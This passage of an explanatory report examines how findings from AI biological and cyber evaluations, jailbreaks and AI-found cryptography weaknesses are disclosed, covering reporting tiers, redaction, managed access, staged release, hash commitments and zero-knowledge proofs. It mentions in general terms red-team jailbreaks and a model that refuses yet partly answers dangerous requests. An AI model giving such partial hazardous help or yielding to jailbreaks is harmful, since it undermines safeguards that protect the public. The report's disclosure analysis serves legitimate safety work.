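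Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The original result was correct, but the reassuring explanation for it was at least partly wrong. Policymakers need to know this, and they can learn it from a few counts without reading any conversations.

The first result had already influenced expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after the forecasters learned of the trial's result and saw each other's estimates. Publishing a null result can help people agree, but it can also make them agree too soon if nobody can examine the reasons for it.

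### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts the contents of a biological evaluation by who should see them. The first tier is for the public. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The third is for those who have to act on the information, usually the developer and sometimes a government. An asterisk marks items that may move to another tier depending on the result.

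| Tier | Item | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | What the evaluation set out to learn |
| Public | Scientific domain | The broad field, such as virology |
| Public | High-level methods | Whether it was a test, red-teaming or a trial, and roughly what it involved |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | Full details |
| Public | Participant profile | Participants' knowledge of biology and experience with AI |
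| Public | Models tested* | Which models the evaluators used |
| Public | Task examples* | Examples that carry little risk |
| Public | Analysis methodology* | How the evaluators calculated the results |
| Public | Key high-level findings* | Scores, human performance and the general level of risk |
| Public | Results on public benchmarks | Full results |
| Public | Study limitations | Problems such as low statistical power or bias |
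| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models* | Detailed accounts of who might cause harm and how |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | The detailed design of sensitive or proprietary evaluations |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis* | What the results imply about particular harms |
| Trusted networks | Model enhancements* | Tools or extra training that drew more out of the model |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities* | How to exploit a particular model |
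| Private | Training data | Data that made the model better at a biological test |
| Private | Private datasets | Unpublished evaluation material |

A vulnerability can move to a wider tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that many experts wanted details of model enhancements to be public, but there was no consensus. It therefore suggests publishing the effort involved, such as the number of hours, and sharing the technique only within trusted networks.

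The tiers are least helpful in the hardest case, when a model that is already public has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The forum says that evaluators should name a public model, because outside experts can then help to deal with the problem, but should not name a model with such a weakness. The tiers do not specify which rule takes priority, and the decision often falls to the developer that disclosing the name would embarrass.

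Researchers have also been more open than the forum recommends in its tiers, which would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private. Hong and colleagues published a long account of their methods after an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication.

### What a reader needs

The tiers mainly answer the question of what is safe to reveal. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, approach the problem from the reader's side. STREAM is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, in six groups:

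- what threat the test concerns, and what result would point towards or away from danger
- how the evaluators built and graded the test
- which version of the model they used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance
- the scores, the uncertainty and the number of runs
- how humans performed, or why there is no human comparison
- how the developer reached its conclusion, and what would have changed its mind

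Under STREAM, a report should include at least one sample question, but evaluators may black out most of it. If another detail is too sensitive to publish, the report can still meet the standard if evaluators show the detail to an independent body and print that body's statement about it. STREAM scores measure only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough account of a dangerous model would score well. The standard does not fully cover red-teaming or randomised trials.

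*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025 and came out before STREAM. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

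Even a small omission could change how readers understood a result. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. On the harder version that the test's creators recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used but not that this format could hide an improvement.

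SecureBio's rules for publishing results from its own tests require it to withhold hazardous material. It identifies this material using a list of requests that it believes models should refuse and, where needed, advice from academics, civil society and governments. Developers see the report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they cannot have unfavourable findings removed. SecureBio says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It publishes overall scores rather than answers to individual questions, partly so that developers cannot tune a model to the test, and it keeps some questions private to check for such tuning.

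The rule on unfavourable findings is the most important of these, because a developer can honestly believe that a bad result is hazardous to disclose and will also have a commercial reason to believe it.

### One result, sentence by sentence

SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and published its own report. The table sorts sentences by the forum's tiers. Two are hypothetical sentences that the report could have contained, and the rest paraphrase it.

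| Sentence | Tier | Did SecureBio publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than any expert who took it | Public, as a key finding | Yes |
| We had access for a week, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off | Public, as part of the methods | Yes |
| We did not systematically test whether jailbreaks would defeat the safeguards | Public, as a limitation | Yes |
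| The model sometimes refused a request but still gave part of the answer | Unclear | Yes, in general terms |
| An extract from such a refusal, with the aim and the correct answers blacked out | Public, as a harmless example | Yes |
| The same extract with nothing blacked out | Private | No |
| A particular wording that reliably gets the model to answer a particular dangerous request | Private, at least until OpenAI fixes it | No |

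The first sentence shows why STREAM calls for a human comparison. The 52% score was the highest SecureBio had recorded, but on its own it suggests a model that fails half the time. The report gives the number of questions, the margin of error and the refusal rate, and notes that experts often answered only some of the questions. Like the companies' reports, it does not state what score would have shown the model to be safe.

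The fourth sentence is the difficult one because a strict reader of the tiers could call it a vulnerability in a named model. SecureBio was still right to publish it. Without it, people who judge a model by how often it refuses would overestimate its safety, and an attacker would learn little from the general statement that they couldn't find out by using the model for a few minutes.

SecureBio concluded that the model could still help experts with sophisticated planning, but could not say how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user. Readers therefore learn that the model is highly capable, but not how dangerous it was once OpenAI released it with its filters on.

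### Do company reports support their claims?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) mainly criticizes the reports for missing reasoning rather than missing data. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or clearly beat experts on most of its biological tests, but did not explain why it still concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for high risk. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern, but mostly did not say what its thresholds meant or which tests led to that conclusion.

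He also suspects that companies underestimate their models because they do not try hard enough to get good results from them. In his clearest example, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

These examples are from 2025, and some companies have since published more, but outside reviewers still give companies low grades. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on how they assess risk. The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and four companies failed. The grade covers the quality of the testing as well as disclosure, so it does not show that secrecy alone is the problem.

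A company can make the right decision even if its report is weak. Epoch AI also found that the published evaluations provide only limited evidence about real risk, but it judged that Anthropic had been largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Incomplete evidence can justify precautions much more easily than it can justify the claim that a model doesn't need them.

### Which omissions protect the public?

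Developers can reply that a fuller report would be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting on these evaluations may increase the risks they are meant to measure. This danger is generally a good reason to omit details that would help an attacker, but not details that would only help a reader judge the claim.

Test answers, successful jailbreaks, participants' attack plans and the names of particular biological or chemical agents would all help an attacker. Few readers need them, and a company should not have to apologise for leaving them out.

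Other omissions don't make anyone safer. The human scores missing from the Gemini report were available in published papers. When Reed and colleagues added them, they found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. That comparison would not have helped an attacker, but it changes what a legislator would conclude. The same is true of the number of participants, the margin of error, the format of the questions, whether the filters were on, and what result would have changed the company's mind.

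Publishing the threshold lets other people see if the developer changes it. There is a real worry that a developer will aim for results just below the threshold, but it could do that without publishing, since it already knows what the threshold is.

Details that help both groups are the hardest to decide on. A full account of how testers improved a model's performance would let outsiders judge whether they had tried hard enough, but it might also show an attacker how to make the same improvements. The report can give the number of hours and attempts and the general type of tools, and an independent body can examine the rest. Transcripts raise the same problem. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial was possible because outside specialists could read the transcripts, and its main finding was safe to publish.

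Gupta and colleagues published their rule, their sample sizes and results for every type of weapon. They described the model only as a pre-release frontier model, which makes the details less useful to an attacker but also prevents outsiders from telling which product passed the second test or checking whether it still does.

Companies can also leave out details to protect trade secrets, which is sometimes legitimate but has nothing to do with public safety. They should therefore explain each important omission, so that regulators can tell whether the missing detail is commercially confidential or could help someone make a weapon. The two cases call for different responses from a regulator.

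### Reassuring and alarming results

The forum's tiers allow different disclosure standards for reassuring and alarming findings. The forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the evaluation has found little to exploit. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall level of risk.

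This is reasonable, because a claim of safety is often what allows a company to release a model, so it deserves the most scrutiny. But reassuring results can also be hazardous to publish. A detailed account of where a model failed shows an attacker what to try again with the next model, and the models in the laboratory trial were out of date within months.

The larger danger is that alarming results are never published. Suppose ten teams each repeated the laboratory trial with a model that doubled the odds of success. With a 36% chance of detecting this, three or four teams would find a significant effect and six or seven would not. If the teams with alarming results kept quiet, the public would see only the six or seven trials that found no significant effect. Readers would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't help, even if every published report were accurate.

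Withholding a report can also suggest that the result was bad, if people know that the company publishes every reassuring trial. Attackers can draw this inference too, and learn which model might help them. METR avoids a similar problem by refusing to confirm even harmless facts about its access to companies, but a company that has already published several reports can't easily do this.

Some alarming results do get published. Zhang and colleagues reported a large effect in models that were already public, and added that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. Gupta and colleagues disclosed the radiological result after dealing with it. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five worrying cases of scientists using Claude for biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Outsiders cannot know how many other results stayed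 private.

Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began work, which makes a missing result easier to notice. Approval for publication was less independent, because the advisory board included a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, which helped pay for the trial and whose members include the companies that made the models. The paper discloses this, and there is no sign that it affected the outcome. But the result was fairly reassuring, so nobody knows how the board would have treated an alarming one.

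A fairer rule would set the same minimum disclosure for every trial before its result is known. The public would learn that the trial took place, which model it tested, the number and characteristics of the participants, whether the safeguards were on, and the size of the effect with its margin of error. The developer could delay publishing an alarming result while it strengthened its safeguards, but only until a date fixed in advance. For an open-weight model, that date would have to fall before the release.

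## Sharing or proving a finding without publishing the method

Blacking out prompts and transcripts makes a report less useful to attackers, but stops outsiders from checking the result. Researchers have tried to reduce this trade-off by showing the missing material to selected people, releasing a model in stages, and using cryptography to prove facts about a document without revealing it.

### Redaction and levels of access

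The Frontier Model Forum's tiers apply only to biological evaluations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a broader scheme with four levels. The last two columns of the table show what each level means for attackers and readers.

| Level | What the researcher releases | What an attacker gets | Whom readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, test procedure and overall results | Everything | Nobody, if they can check the work themselves |
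| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details | The result, and hints about the missing parts | The researcher |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | The public summary, unless someone leaks the rest | The outsiders and whoever chose them |
| L3, delayed release | The fact that the material exists and the reason for withholding it, then the material itself | A warning now and the material later | The researcher, until the release |

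A researcher can combine levels of disclosure, for example by publishing scores, giving the prompts to vetted testers and setting a date for releasing the rest. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects.

Redaction fails if readers can work out the missing part from what remains, as attackers probably did when Madhavapeddy proposed a public fix for a web library. It can also hide a weak result, because the researcher decides what to black out. Navaie would therefore have a committee approve each restriction. The committee would include a reviewer with no connection to the study and normally an outside expert. Its members would record who could misuse the material, how much harm that could do, whether a milder restriction would be enough and when to reconsider. They would sign a public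 log entry, and anyone who objected could get a second review from a committee with at least half new members.

This is only a proposal, and it would be a lot of work for a small team. Full publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Navaie found that none of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent check of its main claim, though the sample was tiny and one person did all the coding.

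### Managed access to the protein-design data

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer detected them. The software checks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, and the redesigned proteins had different sequences but might still have been toxic. Horvitz recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that thousands of redesigned versions of one toxin got past the software at two major suppliers.

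The team handled this like a software flaw. It told a few trusted contacts, including some in government, and spent ten months working confidentially with suppliers and biosecurity organisations on tests and fixes. It published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the fixes.

The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to do with its data and code. Some wanted full publication so that researchers could repeat the work, and others wanted restraint. Under the compromise described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive material and sorts it into tiers, from low-risk summaries to working software. Researchers who want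 access state their identity, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The NSABB had no provision for declassification, no successor organisation and no endowment when it recommended restricted sharing of the H5N1 papers.

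The public learns that the weakness existed and how well the updated software works. Attackers also learn that redesigned proteins can defeat older software, which puts suppliers that have not updated at greater risk. Everyone has to trust the committee's judgement and the discretion of each person it approves, because a single leak could not be undone.

IBBIS also has an interest in the research whose data it holds. Its technical lead helped write the *Science* paper, and Microsoft funds the scheme. A scientist who suspects an error in the paper therefore has to request the data from an organisation that took part in the work. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has turned away a critic, but an appeal to outsiders, like the one Navaie proposes, would make the arrangement more credible.

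In July 2026 much the same team used IBBIS again for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026), which tested four of the updated programs on short fragments of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected fragments of only 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. Readers can learn these results without seeing any dangerous sequences. This second use shows that the scheme can store another set of data, but not how easily an outsider can get access.

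### Staged release and GPT-2

In a staged release, a developer first releases weaker versions of a model, or gives a strong model to a few users, and watches what happens. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news and reviews, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. It released a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

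With the last release, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its research partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version before it. Other partners found that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

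Some critics called the exercise a publicity stunt. The Brown University students who thought it futile published their copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full version.

The absence of known misuse doesn't show whether delaying GPT-2's full release helped. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI could also have missed some misuse, since successful fake text goes unnoticed. The staged release did produce the Cornell ratings and the detector before the final decision, and a developer that releases everything on the first day can't use such evidence to change its mind.

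According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure, access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic wanted them to start fixing their software before similar models became widely available. The model runs on hosted servers, so Anthropic can cut off a user, whereas OpenAI could not recall a copy of GPT-2. But everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's claims about what the model could do, and companies outside the group had to wait for help.

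### Committing to a secret document

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had to support Anthropic's claims about the model while nearly all the flaws it had found were still unpatched. They described some of these flaws without naming the software, and admitted that this made their claims hard to verify. They also published cryptographic commitments so that they could be held accountable later.

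A commitment uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of letters and digits called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A good hash function makes it infeasible to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to find a second file with the same hash.

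Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in December. She writes a full report, adds a long string of random characters at the end and publishes only the hash of the whole text. In March, after the developer has responded, she publishes the text itself. Anyone can check that its hash matches, which shows that she had exactly this report in December. She can't have added a detail in February, and the developer can't claim to have found the jailbreak before she had done any work on it.

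The random characters matter if the report is short. Without them, if the report said only "The flaw is in product A", an attacker could hash the same sentence with the name of every likely product until one hash matched.

A commitment is not evidence that the report is true. A researcher can hash a false or mistaken report, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty". The public learns almost nothing from a hash until the researcher reveals the file, which she may never do. She could also commit to ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true.

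Anthropic makes this kind of selection harder by keeping a public ledger, which listed 7,349 commitments on 2 November 2026. At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. The company adds the severity and the date of discovery once it has reported the flaw, and names the software and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws a commitment, the hash stays on the list with a note. The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes, because they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared on the page. Proving when a hash appeared requires a copy of the page kept by someone outside the company.

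An attacker learns nothing useful from a well-made hash, but may learn something from the text around it. Carlini and colleagues grouped their hashes under headings such as "Lock screen bypass on smart phone", from which an attacker can learn what kind of flaw to look for.

Commitments could also help when companies might prefer not to publish alarming trial results. If an evaluator hashed her report before the developer reviewed it, and an independent body kept a copy, anyone who later saw both versions could tell whether the developer had changed the conclusions. Her contract would have to allow this, and the hash alone could not force the developer to publish.

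### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment, because it can show that a claim about a secret is true. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. A program adds two secret numbers and prints the total. The person who knows the numbers runs it and gets a proof that the program ran correctly and printed 5. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If the program instead tests a secret attack, the finder can prove that the attack works without revealing it.

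Google used such a proof for a real security finding in March 2026. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects cryptocurrencies, web traffic and electronic passports, but a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that an attack on the kind Bitcoin uses would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. This was about a twentieth of the previous estimate. Once the machine had done the preparatory work, it could recover a private key in about nine minutes.

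The Google team had previously published its circuits, which are the detailed instructions a quantum computer would follow. This time it withheld them and published a proof that they existed. The proof worked as follows:

1. The team gave a secret circuit to a public program and published the circuit's hash.
2. The program generated 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own data, so that the team could not simply choose easy ones.
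3. It checked that the circuit performed one step of the attack correctly on all of them. The step, called point addition, accounts for most of the cost.
4. It counted the qubits and the Toffoli gates, which are expensive basic operations, and confirmed that neither exceeded the published limit.

A circuit that got one addition in a thousand wrong would pass all the tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. Occasional errors would not stop the attack from working anyway.

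The proof covers only that one step. Readers still have to accept the fairly standard calculation that leads from it to the whole attack, and the assumptions about future hardware behind the figures of 500,000 qubits and nine minutes. The proof also reveals two general features of the method, but Babbush and colleagues note that other recent designs share both.

#### A forged proof

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits forged a proof for an impossible circuit that appeared to be better than either of Google's and to need no Toffoli gates. The company had found bugs in Google's checking program that let it hide operations from the counter and use steps that no quantum computer can perform. Google's original software accepted the forgery, and nobody could have told it from a genuine proof by looking at it.

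Google corrected the program, and Google's scientific claims were unaffected. But the forgery shows that a zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the scientists' word with trust in the checking program, the compiler and the proof system, which few people are qualified to inspect. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it.

#### Two months of secrecy

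Around 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuits, which used almost as few qubits as Google's and fewer gates. The qubit and gate counts are for one point addition and come from Trail of Bits and *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), an article on PostQuantum, a consultant's website.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
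|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google, was not surprised. He explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that his team had already published the key technique in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and worked out the rest. Anyone who withholds a method should therefore check what they have already published about its parts.

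#### Could a zero-knowledge proof work for a jailbreak?

A researcher could in principle prove that she has a prompt that makes a particular model give dangerous answers, but this would be much harder in practice than Google's case. Such proofs take a lot of computing power because they have to cover every step of a computation, and a large model performs an enormous number of steps for each answer. For a hosted model, only the developer has the weights needed to produce the proof. The proof would also need a reliable automatic test of whether an answer is dangerous, and MLCommons could not yet get its own evaluator to judge some kinds of harm accurately enough. Showing the jailbreak to one trusted expert is much easier and probably more convincing.

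### Does the announcement give too much away?

All these methods reveal that a finding exists, and Gidney now thinks that this is enough to defeat the secrecy. Saying "we have a solution but won't share it" attracts people to the problem, and Google's paper led directly to a public competition to design better circuits. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals and governments can also learn from an announcement whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that researchers in his field should "just publish openly".

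The argument for disclosure is that defenders need to know how much time they have. Babbush and colleagues warn that people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may adopt a "wait-and-see" attitude. Replacing the cryptography in a cryptocurrency is slow. Announcing the finding without evidence would not have been enough either. Google argues in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) that an unsupported estimate can itself do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence.

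Gidney does not dispute that defenders need this information, and he wants to publish more. The circuits stayed secret only briefly, but this supports him only in part. Schrottenloher was already an expert on these attacks and had recently published other circuits for them, so he might have found the new ones without Google's announcement. He published his result, but an attacker would have kept quiet, so nobody knows whether someone else found the circuits in less than two months.

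A short delay helps more when defenders can act quickly. Two months makes little difference when the repair takes years and no machine can yet carry out the attack, and publishing the circuits would have let other scientists check and improve them from the start. A developer might need less than two months to respond to a jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon, so hiding the prompt for that long would be very valuable.

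The number of defenders matters too, as it did in the warning about mirror bacteria. Microsoft's team could quietly contact a few dozen suppliers and software makers, so most of the screening problem was fixed before the team announced it. Google could not quietly warn everyone who runs or uses a cryptocurrency, so an early public warning was hard to avoid. A finder who has to warn the public early should assume that other people will soon work out the method.

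## When governments ask researchers to withhold a finding

Microsoft's team consulted officials about its protein-design data but decided for itself what to disclose. Sometimes a government wants to make that decision. The United States sought a court order to block an article on the hydrogen bomb. It has also asked for cooperation, first from academic cryptographers and recently from AI companies.

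### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from published material and interviews, without access to classified documents. He wanted to show that secrecy greatly discouraged public debate about nuclear weapons while doing little to protect the design.

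In *United States v. Progressive*, the government sued to stop publication. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which it read as making information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The judge, Robert Warren, also had to consider the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that the government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

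Warren found that the government had met this test, and on 26 March he blocked the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He also reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's freedom of expression, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war.

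A weakness of his comparison is that a large enough catastrophe will outweigh any loss of free speech unless the court also asks how likely the catastrophe is and how much the article adds to what a foreign government could find out anyway. The harm is also hard to call "immediate" if a country needs years to build a bomb.

The case ended before an appeal court could rule on these questions. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had worked out much of the same material. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. The order had delayed publication by about six months, and people had learned from the lawsuit that the article was worth reading.

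### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish work on cryptography that the agency would have preferred to keep secret. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional society, warning that such publications might break arms-export rules. He said he was writing as a private citizen, but many academics took his letter as a threat.

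The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an agreement with researchers. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers send the agency their papers before publication and that the agency explain any changes it wanted. If the agency and an author disagreed, a five-member committee would give its opinion. The agency would choose only two of the committee's members, and the author would still make the final decision. George Davida, a computer scientist in the study group, dissented because he thought any restraint was unnecessary and would damage research.

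Some researchers voluntarily sent in their papers, but the practice faded as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer then gave a copy of the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The voluntary bargain was much milder than the court order, but both bound only people whom the government knew about and could reach.

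### Three findings in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which show who signed a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. A scheme with 128 bits of strength should take about 2^128 steps to break. Halving that to 64 bits leaves 2^64 steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

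Officials were already worried about more serious discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks between the government and the leading AI companies that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

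By late November there were rumours online that AI had broken a major cipher. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that outside researchers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group lists 21 members, who advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell.

On 30 November Anthropic published a second set of results, about the lattice mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. These standards are meant to resist quantum computers and are replacing older cryptography. Matishak and Martin report that the company showed the results to the review group and the US government before publishing them. The attack has no practical effect today, but Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of two of the standards.

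Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the third finding, which concerns cryptography that people already rely on. Anthropic stresses that the finding is unrelated to the lattice papers.

| | HAWK | Lattice standards | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use? | No | Yes, and spreading | Yes, widely |
| Practical threat now? | None to users | No | Not immediate or widespread, according to US agencies |
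| Remedy | Withdraw the candidate | Keep watching, and have alternatives ready | Replace the cryptography |
| Published | The attack | The mathematics | That weaknesses exist |

### Why the companies withheld only one

Publishing the HAWK attack did not endanger anyone's messages because nobody was using HAWK. It also helped the experts choosing a standard, who needed the method to check the result. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, the government might have approved a weak scheme that would have taken years to remove.

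Deployed cryptography takes years to replace, so an ordinary patch embargo would have to last for years to stop attackers from using a new method before defenders have finished. The NSA estimates that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Current plans are faster, and Matishak and Martin report that an executive order in June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest.

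The chance that someone else will find the weaknesses is harder to weigh, because it supports both secrecy and openness. The companies used unreleased models, so few outsiders could repeat the search now. But two companies found weaknesses separately, and others will catch up. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If so, a Chinese company that looked in the same places might find the same weaknesses by early March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own cryptography months after that. Withholding the method can therefore give defenders some time to migrate, but probably not enough for all of them to finish.

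Some of the harm may also have begun already. The NSA warned in its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A medical record sent today may need to stay private for 30 years, and switching to stronger cryptography next year cannot protect a copy that someone has already recorded. This is a strong reason to tell people early that they need to switch, even without telling them how the attack works.

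### The announcements of December

On 2 December the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies' discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat". In accompanying guidance, it told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. As Matishak and Martin note, it did not say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods, and none was approved for national security systems anyway. It also suggested that stronger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, could serve as a stopgap.

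The same day, the NSA published a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies had concluded, in consultation with the companies, that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

Both messages can be true. A weakness may be useless to an ordinary criminal now and still threaten military information that must stay secret for decades. But the agencies did not explain this, and a hospital or a bank could not tell which message was meant for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, added little. Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms and seemed to address only the lattice research. Soghoian found the NSA more informative, although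 many cryptographers distrust the agency.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping people develop new attacks. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, notes that the companies named neither the affected cryptography nor the models that found the weaknesses.

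#### The reported pause

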